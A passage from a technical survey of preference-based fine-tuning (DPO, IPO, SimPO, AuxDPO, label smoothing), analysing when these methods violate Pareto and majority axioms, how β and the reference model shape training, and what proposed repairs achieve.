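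In practice, the damage need not be severe. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the reference model's in 77.3% of comparisons for one model series and 67.3% for another. Against a variant of DPO that adds a term for imitating good responses, DPO won 44% and 46% of comparisons. These figures are consistent with modest harm from over-optimisation, but they come from prompts much like those used in training, where unseen responses are least likely to be strange.

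DPO can satisfy both axioms and still have this problem. In the example with t = 5, a has a higher implicit reward than b and is also more probable, so both axioms hold on the pair that annotators judged. Yet the model almost always generates c, which no annotator has seen.

### What finite training does

Training stops after a finite number of steps, so no probability actually reaches zero. How close it comes depends on how fast the gap grows. Take a single pair that x always wins, and let Δ be the number of nats by which training has shifted the log-odds towards x. The implicit reward gap is βΔ. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β enters the gradient of the loss twice, since the size of the gradient with respect to Δ is

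β · σ(−βΔ).

The first β scales every update. The second determines how quickly the updates shrink as the gap grows.

In the tabular setting, one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η increases Δ by 2ηβ · σ(−βΔ). Adding up the steps gives

βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = β² · T,

where T is 2η times the number of steps. Once β²T is large, Δ is close to log(β²T)/β, so the gap grows with the logarithm of training time. The table gives the shift in nats.

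| β | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 44 | 457 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 46 | 92 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The claim that β does not matter is therefore true only in the limit. Suppose the reference favours y by 20 nats. Training reverses this preference at T ≈ 840 if β is 0.1, and at T ≈ 485 million if β is 1. If β is 5, the reversal would take until T ≈ 10^42, so in practice the model keeps favouring y. A large β keeps the model close to the reference by slowing training, without changing where training leads.

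Small values of β have the opposite problem. Lowering β is supposed to let the model move further, but it also shrinks the updates. At T = 100, the model moves much less at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ. The final shift is then

Δ = log(β/τ − 1)/β

for β above 2τ, and nothing happens below that. The shift is largest when β is about 4.6τ.

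To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. Of the four β values in the main comparison, 0.002 produced the largest final KL divergence from the reference model, 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest values, the model barely changed. A finer sweep of β matched the shape of the formula, with τ at about 0.0006 and a peak near β = 0.003.

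This peak is far below the usual default of 0.1, so at ordinary values a larger β still meant less movement in these runs. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and its variant AdamW rescale their steps, which partly compensates for small gradients. Kruzhilov found the suppression under AdamW only at very small β. Shrinking gradients also slow Adam much less than they slow plain gradient descent, which helps explain why the three-response policies of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues came so close to the degenerate limit at every β within 18,000 steps.

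These dynamics also limit the earlier advice to choose β small enough to preserve unanimous preferences, because that advice assumes training reaches the optimum. If β is so small that the updates vanish, the model stays near the reference and keeps whatever Pareto failures the reference has. The loss does not reliably show whether the model reached the optimum or stayed near the reference, because it depends only on the product of β and Δ. Kruzhilov reports runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences from the reference differ several-fold.

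### Whether an explicit reward model avoids the problem

RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, so fitting deterministic preferences exactly also requires infinite rewards. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and smaller than the best fit to the data would require. The KL penalty in the reinforcement learning step can therefore still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

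The argument is consistent with the theory, because their proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum assumes that a best-fitting reward exists, which excludes the degenerate case. As an example of how the protection would work, a single label for x over y, with the squared penalty from above at λ = 0.01, gives an optimal reward gap of 3.9. With β = 5 and a uniform reference, the final policy then favors x over y by odds of only 2.2 to 1, whereas under DPO the odds have no limit.

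But the paper contains no experiment with a reward model, and the protection in this calculation comes from the penalty. A developer could add the same penalty to DPO's implicit rewards. Without an explicit penalty, stopping early keeps the rewards finite in both methods, and it isn't obvious which moves the policy further. If both use the same learning rate and number of steps, so that T = 100, and RLHF optimises its policy exactly, the reward model reaches a gap of 4.6. At β = 0.1 this shifts the policy by 46 nats, about ten times as far as DPO does, because DPO's updates contain the factor β and the reward model's do not. At β = 1 the two methods move it equally far, and at β = 5 DPO moves it further. Developers choose the two learning rates separately, so these numbers are a poor guide to any particular system, but they show that underfitting is not unique to reward models.

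The available comparison of the two methods, however, favors DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained models with DPO and with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, and PPO did worse. During training, PPO produced responses unlike those the reward model had learned from. The reward model scored them too highly, and the policy learned to exploit these errors. DPO avoided this failure because it does not use a reward model to score new responses. The paper treats DPO's overfitting to its training labels as a separate problem. Because PPO failed for a different reason, the result does not refute the claim about deterministic labels, but it counts against the broader idea that a separate reward model makes training safer.

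Where a regularised reward model protects the reference policy's influence, it also brings back the policy-level Pareto failure. With the reward gap capped at 3.9 and β at 0.1, a response that the reference policy favours by more than 39 nats stays more probable than its alternative, even if every annotator prefers the alternative. Unregularised DPO would eventually reverse that ordering.

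## Whether a limited policy class brings back the Pareto failure

In the tabular setting, DPO's implicit rewards preserve unanimous preferences when annotators give complete rankings. But they can reverse a unanimous preference if the policy class, the set of distributions the model can represent, is too small.

### Log-linear policies inherit the linear theorem

A simple limited class gives each response a fixed list of numerical features φ(y) and lets training choose one weight per feature:

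π_θ(y) = exp(θ · φ(y)) / Z(θ),

where θ · φ(y) is the weighted sum of the features. Such a policy is log-linear, because its log-probabilities are linear in the features up to a constant. If the reference belongs to the same class, with weights θ_ref, the implicit reward is

β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) = β(θ − θ_ref) · φ(y) + constant.

The constant cancels in comparisons. If w = β(θ − θ_ref), then w ranges over all possible weights as θ does, so minimising the DPO loss is the same problem as fitting a linear Bradley–Terry reward with weights w. The best w depends only on the comparisons and the features, so β and the reference cannot change the order of the implicit rewards, as in the tabular setting. They affect only the policy's final weights, θ_ref + w/β.

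The theorem of Ge and colleagues therefore also applies to log-linear policies. The best linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference, so the implicit reward of a log-linear policy can too. With a uniform reference, responses with higher implicit reward get higher probability, so the policy also reverses the preference, at every β.

A single feature is enough to produce the failure in the five-voter profile. Let the feature be 3 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c. The class then allows only two strict rankings: a, c, b if w is positive and b, c, a if w is negative. The second respects the unanimous preference for b over c, and two of the five annotators hold exactly that ranking. DPO picks the first. At w = 0, the slope of the log-likelihood is the sum of each response's feature times its wins in excess of five,

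3 · (6 − 5) − 1 · (7 − 5) + 0 · (2 − 5) = 1.

The slope is positive and the log-likelihood is concave, so the best w is positive, about 0.031. The table compares the result with the tabular optimum for a uniform reference.

| Response | Tabular reward | One-feature reward | Tabular probability at β = 0.1 | One-feature probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.305 | 0.092 | 4.5% | 59% |
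| b | 0 | −0.031 | 95.5% | 17% |
| c | −1.546 | 0 | under 0.001% | 24% |

The restriction has swapped one failure for another. The Condorcet winner a now comes first, but c has moved above b.

The feature cannot express the ranking that three of the annotators hold, but the Pareto failure does not depend on this limitation, because in the theorem's construction every annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward.

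### How near-duplicates cause the reversal

The construction starts with three responses and two features, which we can call length and accuracy. Response a is at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). A majority ranks a over b over c, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. The rewards that best fit these rankings are equally spaced. The three responses are equally spaced in length but not in accuracy, so the fit uses length alone. With a 60–40 split, the weights are about 0.27 on length and 0 on accuracy.

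Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c is at (−ε, δε), with ε small and δ between 0 and 1, so it is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than c. The minority cares only about brevity and prefers the copy. The majority likes length but puts more than 1/δ times as much weight on accuracy, so it prefers the copy too. (The original proof gives the majority equal weights on length and accuracy, which would make it prefer c.) When the copies are close enough to the originals, they barely change the fitted weights. The reward still increases with length and puts almost no weight on accuracy, so it ranks the copy below c.

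Hollender and Kraiczy get the same failure with four responses by copying only one. They also show that three responses avoid the failure if their features don't lie on a line. A linear reward can then give them any three values, up to a common constant, so the tabular guarantee applies. Their construction needs more responses for richer classes. For polynomial rewards of degree k, it uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

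The polynomial result transfers to DPO if the log-probabilities of both the policy and the reference are polynomials of that degree, up to a constant, because their difference is then also such a polynomial. The result for small neural networks transfers less directly, because an implicit reward is the difference between two networks, and representing that difference usually requires a wider network than either.

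Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights, which arises because the loss penalises large reward differences on disputed pairs. Within this limit, the weights mainly fit the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are frequent comparisons and those between responses with very different features. Fitting a unanimous preference between two near-duplicates reduces the loss very little.

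They show that an explicit limit on the weights can produce the failure with only one annotator. The first steps of DPO training can have a similar effect. Suppose an annotator with weights (0.5, 1) compares x at (1, 0), y at (0, 0) and z at (−0.01, 0.01), and so ranks them x, z, y. The first gradient step from the reference moves w in the direction of the summed differences between winners and losers. That sum is (2, 0), so after one step DPO ranks y above z, although the only annotator prefers z. Longer training corrects this, because some weights reproduce all three preferences. When annotators disagree, the optimum itself can contain such a reversal, which longer training doesn't fix.

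### When the reference lies outside the class

Training usually starts from the reference, which then belongs to the policy class by construction. But a developer can also measure change against a different model, whose probabilities the trained model may be unable to reproduce. Suppose

log π_ref(y) = θ_ref · φ(y) + h(y) + constant,

where h(y) is the part that no choice of weights can match. The implicit reward becomes

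w · φ(y) − β h(y) + constant.

In the tabular setting, training can adjust each probability to cancel h. Here training cannot remove h, which acts as an offset that grows with β, so the order of the implicit rewards can depend on both β and the reference policy.

This example uses the one-feature policy again, with a reference that is uniform except for c. The reference makes c about 2.7 times as probable as each other response in one case (h(c) = 1) and about 0.37 times as probable in the other (h(c) = −1). The table gives the implicit reward of b minus that of c, so a negative number means that DPO reverses the unanimous preference.

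| β | Uniform reference | Reference favours c by 1 nat | Reference disfavours c by 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.031 | −0.020 | −0.042 |
| 0.1 | −0.031 | 0.077 | −0.139 |
| 1 | −0.031 | 1.04 | −1.11 |

The reversal is largest with the reference that gives c a low probability, in line with the annotators' preferences. The policy cannot make c as improbable as this reference does, so c gets a positive implicit reward. The opposite happens with the reference that gives c a high probability, and DPO passes the reward-level test once β exceeds about 0.03.

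The policy-level test gives a different result. With the reference that favours c, the trained model still gives c more probability than b until β reaches log 1.5, or about 0.41. A larger β protects the reference's preference for c in the tabular setting but not in this class, because the policy here cannot represent that preference. With a limited class and a reference outside it, implicit rewards are therefore a poor guide to what the model will write.

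### DPO as a misspecified estimator

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the same restriction without disagreement between annotators. They assume one true reward r* and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward r in the class that minimises

sum over pairs of n(x, y) · KL(p*(x, y) ‖ p_r(x, y)),

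where n(x, y) is the number of comparisons of the pair, and p* and p_r are the true and fitted probabilities that x wins. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of rewards that the policy class can express. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. Otherwise the counts determine where on the surface it ends up.

Their analysis also connects neural networks with the linear theorem. Near the reference, the implicit reward is approximately

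β · ∇log π_ref(y) · (θ − θ_ref),

where ∇log π_ref(y) lists how fast the log-probability of y changes with each parameter. These gradients play the role of features. The approximation becomes accurate as β grows, because the optimal rewards stay bounded and the parameters need to move only about 1/β as far. A large network with a large β therefore behaves approximately like a log-linear policy. This does not mean that it reverses unanimous preferences, since that also requires an unfavourable arrangement of the gradients.

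Their example of a reversal has three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards equivalent to 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so it can raise the middle response's probability only by lowering the best one's. If most comparisons are between middle and worst, DPO learns mainly that middle beats worst, so it raises θ. In the extreme case, the implicit rewards are 1 for middle, 0 for worst and −1 for best. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.85.

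Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β, but this policy is log-linear, so the ranking is the same at every β. The reversal requires quite lopsided comparison counts. If the two pairs that include the best response have equal counts, the reversal occurs only when the middle–worst pair has more than about 3.6 times as many comparisons as either. When best–middle comparisons dominate, DPO ranks the best response first.

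The annotators are noisy and choose best over middle only 73% of the time, so this is not strictly a Pareto failure. If they all reported the true ranking without error, DPO would still be limited to the two rankings the class can produce, middle > worst > best and best > worst > middle, and each reverses at least one unanimous preference. With such error-free data, the restriction also gives the loss a finite optimum, which it would not have in the tabular setting.

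### Whether explicit rewards escape

DPO and RLHF are also no longer equivalent when the policy class is limited. RLHF can first fit an unrestricted reward and then look for the best policy in the class. Gopalan and colleagues point out that, if the reward model is accurate, the resulting policy's average reward cannot fall below that of the reference. DPO has no such guarantee, because limiting the policy class also limits the rewards DPO can represent.

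That advantage does not extend to unanimous preferences. Suppose RLHF chooses the best one-feature policy using the unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards for the five-voter profile, which rank b well above c. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the optimum makes c about 5% more probable than b. The feature cannot raise the probability of a without lowering that of b, and the gain from a outweighs the small loss from b. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum puts nearly all the probability on b. But gradient ascent from the reference starts in the other direction and settles on a policy that nearly always gives a and still makes c more probable than b. So an unrestricted reward model respects unanimous preferences, but the policy trained on it may not.

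### Auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds a free number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each training response, learns these numbers together with the model's parameters, and discards them after training. To stop δ from explaining everything by itself, AuxDPO requires

average over training responses of δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0.

δ may therefore contain only the parts of the reward that would not change which policy RLHF chooses near the reference. Together, the policy and δ can represent any reward, so the class now includes the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the policy then approaches the RLHF solution for large enough β. It also has that solution's weaknesses, including the reversal of b and c at large β.

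They fully fine-tuned three models and measured how often each gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in this rate from the base model on RewardBench v2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. They trained the in-domain runs on 80% of the benchmark and tested them on the rest, and trained the out-of-domain runs on UltraFeedback.

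| Model | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, out-of-domain | AuxDPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO also improved the answers that models generated. Llama3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before it was trained on UltraFeedback. It scored 27.1% after training with DPO and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. AuxDPO again did better than DPO in runs that trained only the last layer or a small adapter.

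These are large gains, but the theory does not explain them well. The constraint has one equation per trainable parameter and one unknown per training response. Gopalan and colleagues say that parameters typically far outnumber training examples. If the responses' gradients are also linearly independent, the only solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, their implementation replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and deliberately keeps δ away from zero. The trained δ may therefore violate the condition the proof depends on, and the gains could come from extra freedom to fit individual labels. The experiments also do not test the Pareto axiom, because they measure accuracy on single preferred–rejected pairs.

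### Linear programs that enforce the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues also add a free number to each response's reward, but they use it to satisfy the axioms directly. Their reward is w · φ(y) + s(y), where s(y) is the slack for response y. A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the weights and slacks with the smallest total absolute slack such that

w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) + s(x) − s(y) ≥ η

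for every pair on which annotators unanimously or by majority prefer x. If the majorities form cycles, the program drops enough majority constraints to break them, but it never drops a unanimous one. The resulting reward satisfies both axioms and ranks any Condorcet winner first.

The slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so the reward for a new response depends only on the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalizes each constraint the linear part fails to meet on its own. They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a deliberation experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each run used 500 questions and 768 features. The table shows how many preferences the linear part reversed.

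| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack with a charge for violations | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The Bradley–Terry row is the best available evidence on how common the Pareto failure is under a linear restriction. The failure occurs with real annotators, but only a tenth as often as majority violations. The experiment did not include an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model, so we cannot tell how many of the majority violations come from the linear restriction and how many from the Borda-like way Bradley–Terry combines votes. The reversal rates also cover only the comparisons used for fitting, and could be higher on new responses.

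The programs transfer easily to a log-linear policy whose reference is in the same class, because the implicit reward is linear in w. One can solve for w and set the policy's weights to θ_ref + w/β. This method replaces the DPO loss instead of repairing it, and it needs several annotators per pair to identify unanimous preferences.

It also guarantees little about the policy unless the margin η is much larger than in these experiments. Nasipuri and colleagues use η = 0.00001. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of that size changes the log-odds by only 0.0001 nats, so almost any lead under the reference policy would remain. Overcoming a lead of 20 nats requires a margin of 2. The program caps each weight at 1 in absolute value, so a larger margin may need more slack, which does not help with new text. In a neural network, the constraints are also no longer linear in the parameters. A developer could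 penalise violations during training, but would lose the guarantee that the program finds a solution.

### How limited large networks are

Whether these failures matter for large models depends on which responses one checks. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses if the features are in general position (no accidental alignments). A large network has far more parameters than a preference dataset has responses. If its gradients are also in general position, it can fit the training responses almost as freely as a tabular policy can, so it should preserve unanimous preferences among them.

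Experiments by Holliday and colleagues partly support this. Adapters trained on one CoVal profile at a time matched the tabular formula closely, but a single Qwen2.5 adapter trained on all 154 profiles for which the formula predicted a noticeable change matched it less well. The mismatch tended to be larger where the formula predicted a bigger move away from the reference. Holliday and colleagues attribute this to interference between profiles.

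The result does not show that the adapter lacked capacity. The adapter had far more adjustable parameters than the 616 candidate probabilities it had to fit. The joint run lasted only 100 steps, and stopping too early would also cause the largest errors where the model had furthest to move. Some CoVal prompts also have two profiles, one for what annotators personally prefer and one for what they think best for the world. If both profiles for a prompt were among the 154, a single policy could not match the formula for each, even in the tabular setting. Longer joint runs with one profile per prompt would help separate these explanations.

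A larger model's richer features do not make the best possible fit worse if they contain all the information in simpler features, because an unrestricted reward built on them can always copy the simpler reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features expose more majority cycles, which no single reward can fit, and extends the argument to DPO. In its experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The higher error with more features must come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward function. For unanimous preferences, richer features are mostly an advantage, because a model that cannot distinguish two responses has to give them the same reward.

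For responses outside the training data, implicit rewards depend entirely on parameters that training adjusted for other responses, however large the network is. If annotators disagree about length in the training data, and nothing in those data depends on accuracy, nothing in training leads the model to reward a small correction that every annotator would prefer. A Pareto test on the training responses cannot detect this problem. A better test would have several annotators rank new responses, including near-duplicates with small improvements, and count how often the model reverses a preference that they all share.

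## Which changes to labels, loss or reference remove the failures

A developer can try to repair DPO by changing the labels, the loss or the reference model. The proposals differ in whether the implicit rewards satisfy the Pareto and majority axioms, whether the policy's probabilities do, whether the optimum is finite, and what drawbacks the repair has. The analysis below returns to the tabular setting with complete rankings, since auxiliary variables and linear programs address the separate problem of a limited policy class. Most of the popular repairs don't remove the majority failure. The simplest repair that does, while keeping the optimum finite, is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice and then soften that label slightly.

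### Majority-vote labels

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing all the votes on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The rewards then follow the Copeland order, as they do with single-label data. They prove that with complete rankings this satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality holds because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and every rival that y beats, so its Copeland score is higher by at least one.

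In the five-voter profile, the labels become a over b, a over c and b over c, and the rewards follow the majority order a, b, c. But a now wins every comparison, so the optimum is degenerate. DPO moves all the probability to a at every β and under every reference, just as it would if all five annotators had ranked a first. This happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so the repair disables the KL penalty in every case where the majority axiom applies.

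Majority cycles keep the optimum finite, and then the reference can still overturn a unanimous preference. Suppose three annotators have these rankings:

- x over y over z over w
- z over w over x over y
- w over x over y over z

All three prefer x to y, but majorities also prefer y to z, z to w and w to x, which completes a cycle. The fitted strengths are 3 for x and w, and 1 for y and z. At β = 0.1, y stays more probable than x if its log-probability under the reference model exceeds that of x by more than 11 nats.

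The proposed loss leaves out pairs whose votes split evenly, so pairs no longer have equal counts and DPO may no longer follow the Copeland order. If x beats y and ties with everything else, while y beats two other responses, then x has one win and y has two. DPO still ranks x above y because x has never lost. Counting a tie as half a win for each side fixes this. With a linear reward, majority labels still secure the majority axiom but not Pareto optimality, as Ge and colleagues showed and Xiao and colleagues note.

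The repair needs several annotators per pair, because the majority vote of one annotator is just that annotator's label. The number needed depends on how much the network pools similar prompts. Suppose a large population divides 60–40 as in the five-voter profile, and a fresh panel labels each prompt by majority vote. Panels of three prefer a to b 64.8% of the time, and panels of five do so 68.3% of the time. All panels prefer b to c. In the pooled data, a has more wins than b only if the panels prefer a to b more than two-thirds of the time, so b stays first with panels of three, but a comes first with panels of five.

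### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a nearly certain one. The winner gets a weight of 1 − ε and the loser ε, so the loss on a comparison becomes

(1 − ε) · loss(y_w beats y_l) + ε · loss(y_l beats y_w).

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trace this version, called conservative DPO, to a 2023 proposal by Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO. Each response now has at least a small share of wins against every response it was compared with. If annotators compared every pair, the data are strongly connected and the optimum is finite.

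Smoothing doesn't change the order of the rewards when all pairs have equal counts. It changes a response's total score against its m − 1 rivals from S to ε(m − 1) + (1 − 2ε)S, which rises with S for any ε below one-half. Smoothing therefore keeps the Borda order when applied to the raw votes, so b stays first in the five-voter profile, and it keeps the Copeland order when applied to majority labels.

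With 10% smoothing of the majority labels in the five-voter profile, the win totals are 1.8 for a, 1.0 for b and 0.2 for c. The balance equation for a, with the strength of b fixed at 1 and that of c at 1/s by symmetry, is

1.8 = s/(s + 1) + s²/(s² + 1).

The solution is s ≈ 5.12, so the strengths of a, b and c are in the ratio 5.12 to 1 to 0.195. The reward gaps between a and b and between b and c are both 1.63. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy assigns 81% probability to a, 16% to b and 3% to c. The rewards and the policy satisfy both axioms.

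A non-uniform reference can still reverse these orders, but a small enough β now preserves both axioms. The smoothed totals of adjacent responses in a majority ranking differ by 1 − 2ε, so their rewards differ by at least 4(1 − 2ε)/m. The same bound holds for unanimous preferences. With four responses, 10% smoothing and β = 0.1, the reference must favour the less preferred response by at least 8 nats of log-probability to reverse either kind of preference. Under ordinary DPO, reversing a unanimous preference takes at least 10 nats, but there is no guaranteed minimum for majority preferences.

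When a majority ranking exists, the smoothed labels give each response a 90% preference over every response ranked below it, so they are strongly transitive. The results of Chen, He and colleagues then imply that sampling also cannot change the order, as long as it covers every response. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, reverses a and b once c makes up more than 20% of the samples.

Relabeling each pair 90–10 in favor of the majority discards the size of the majority. The 3–2 preference for a over b and the 5–0 preference for b over c get the same label, and the fitted gaps are identical. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, a is about 12 million times as probable as b. If one of the three annotators who rank a first swaps a and b, the majority flips and b becomes about 12 million times as probable as a.

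A finite optimum can still be extreme. On a single pair with one label, 10% label smoothing caps the reward gap at log 9, or 2.20. With a uniform reference, that gap gives the preferred response odds of 1.55 to 1 at β = 5 and 3.5 billion to 1 at β = 0.1.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object to smoothing for a different reason. They assume that every annotator's label reflects one true preference but flips at random with probability ε, and they show that smoothing then biases the loss. Their robust DPO uses instead

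[(1 − ε) · loss(y_w beats y_l) − ε · loss(y_l beats y_w)] / (1 − 2ε),

whose average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, it withstood label noise better than conservative DPO. But it makes the degenerate optimum worse. On a pair with only one recorded winner, the weight in the gradient never fades to zero as the gap grows. At ε = 0.1 it levels off at 0.125, and the loss falls without any lower bound. The correction is sensible if dissent is error. If dissent reflects different values, it deletes part of the minority's vote.

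A developer could preserve information about narrow margins by recording them as ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested how near-ties affect DPO. They doubled two translation datasets by adding pairs of nearly equal quality, and added about 14,000 close pairs to a summarisation dataset. The DPO models trained on the enlarged datasets stayed closer to the reference model, but performed worse at nearly every distance from it. Two variants of the loss that give ties their own probability avoided most of this drop in performance. Neither variant caps the gap on a pair that one side always wins, and a developer who records a 3–2 split as a tie is deliberately giving up the majority axiom.

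### Identity preference optimization

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the squared-error loss described earlier, keeps the KL penalty effective when labels are certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it to maximise the policy's plain probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, instead of the unbounded log-odds behind DPO. The loss on a comparison is

[ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β) ]².

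Where annotators disagree, the target gaps of 1/(2β) nats point in opposite directions, and for a pair that splits p to 1 − p they average (p − 1/2)/β. With m responses sampled equally, the optimum given earlier becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/(mβ)) / Z.

Holliday and colleagues identify this as a version of proportional Borda, a known probabilistic voting rule. They prove that the rule avoids DPO's involvement failures when each annotator's points carry a fixed weight. That guarantee doesn't apply to IPO, which averages over annotators, so each annotator's weight shrinks as more join. Suppose one annotator ranks a over b over c and another ranks a over c over b. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the probability of a under IPO is 98.7%. Adding a third annotator who ranks a over b over c lowers it to 98.5%.

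IPO also has the majority failure. In the five-voter profile, a, b and c have Borda scores of 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so IPO puts b above a at every β. Its bounded scores make the violation milder than DPO's. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, IPO gives b 65%, a 33% and c 2%, while DPO gives b more than 95%.

Because of the bound, a unanimous preference guarantees an IPO reward gap of only 1/m, a quarter of DPO's 4/m. With four responses and β = 0.1, if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than 2.5 nats, that response may stay ahead after training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that IPO's target is the reference model's log-odds plus a fixed margin, so the trained model orders every pair correctly only if the margin exceeds the largest lead that the reference model gives a rejected response in the data. To overcome a lead of 46 nats, which occurs in CoVal, β must be below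 about 0.011.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that when each pair has only one label, IPO aims for the same margin on every pair, which exaggerates slight preferences and suppresses strong ones. Smoothed majority labels have the same problem because they also set the same target margin for every pair.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that IPO's regularisation also fails in practice, because its loss, like DPO's, does not constrain responses that nobody compared. If a prompt has one labelled pair, the IPO loss is the same whether the two responses together have 90% of the probability or a billionth of it. The objection is sound, because IPO guarantees a finite gap only between responses that annotators compared.

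Their alternative maximises the average of π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) and adds a term that rewards the model for keeping high probability on the reference model's training texts. On the five-voter profile, ranking a far above b and b far above c brings all three pairs to their best attainable values at once, so a weak enough regularising term gives the majority order without any relabelling. A strong term with uniform reference texts puts b first again. But the gradient almost vanishes on pairs that the model orders wrongly with great confidence. When the wrong response leads by 20 nats, the gradient is about a hundred-millionth of its value at an even split, and training may never correct the pair.

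Holliday and colleagues suggest a further variant, Borda-IPO, which computes every response's Borda score and then regresses the log-ratios on the differences between scores. The developer can fix the weight of each annotator's points, which restores the involvement guarantee. Replacing the Borda scores with Copeland scores would give the majority order, a finite optimum and any desired margin, but would again ignore the size of each majority.

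### Changing β or the reference

A smaller β can fix only the policy-level Pareto failure, because the implicit rewards and the existence of a finite optimum don't depend on β. In the CoVal examples, the reference model's log-probabilities for two responses differ by as much as 116 nats. To guarantee that the policy still follows unanimous preferences among four responses when the reference favors the wrong one by that much, β must be below about 0.009. Kruzhilov's experiments suggest that training with β this small can stall before it reaches the optimum.

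Some methods adjust β during training. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) describes *β-DPO* as adapting the regularisation to the quality of the data. The order of the rewards stays the same if all comparisons for a prompt share one β, but it can change if β varies between pairs. In the five-voter profile, a comes first if the β for comparisons of b with c is less than about 0.22 times or more than about 4.5 times the β for the other pairs. Between those values, b comes first. Adapting β to data quality does not ensure that the adjustment will favour the majority.

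Refreshing the reference, as in the iterative loops described earlier, has an effect similar to lowering β. If a developer reuses the same comparisons in every round, unanimous preferences eventually overcome any lead, but in the five-voter profile b also gains 3.05 nats over a in each round at β = 0.1. Only new samples can change whether a or b gains.

Removing the reference altogether has a clearer effect on the policy-level test. *SimPO* (2024), by Meng and colleagues, defines the reward of a response as

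(β/|y|) · log π(y),

where |y| is its length in tokens. The loss is DPO's, except that it subtracts a margin γ from the reward gap before applying the logistic function. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes, the reward order is then the order of the model's own likelihoods, which is often untrue of DPO. No reference lead can turn a correct reward order into a wrong policy order.

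This holds only for likelihood per token. A 200-token answer at −0.5 nats per token gets a higher SimPO reward than a 10-token answer at −1, but the model is e^90 times as likely to produce the short answer in full. The problem disappears when responses have equal length, and the policy then preserves unanimous preferences. The argument that swapping two rewards would improve the fit requires only that the loss fall as the winner's lead grows, which is true of SimPO's loss.

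SimPO still has the majority failure. Its margin breaks the exact link with Borda scores, but b still comes first in the five-voter profile for every γ ≥ 0. Deterministic labels also remain a problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient and concludes that SimPO drives the model towards saturated probabilities just as DPO does. At γ = 1.4, the upper end of the range the paper calls typical, a pair with a reward gap of 1.4 still has a gradient weight of 0.5, compared with 0.2 under DPO. SimPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that are already in the right order, and it has no reference model to limit how far the rest of the distribution moves.

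### Nash learning from human feedback

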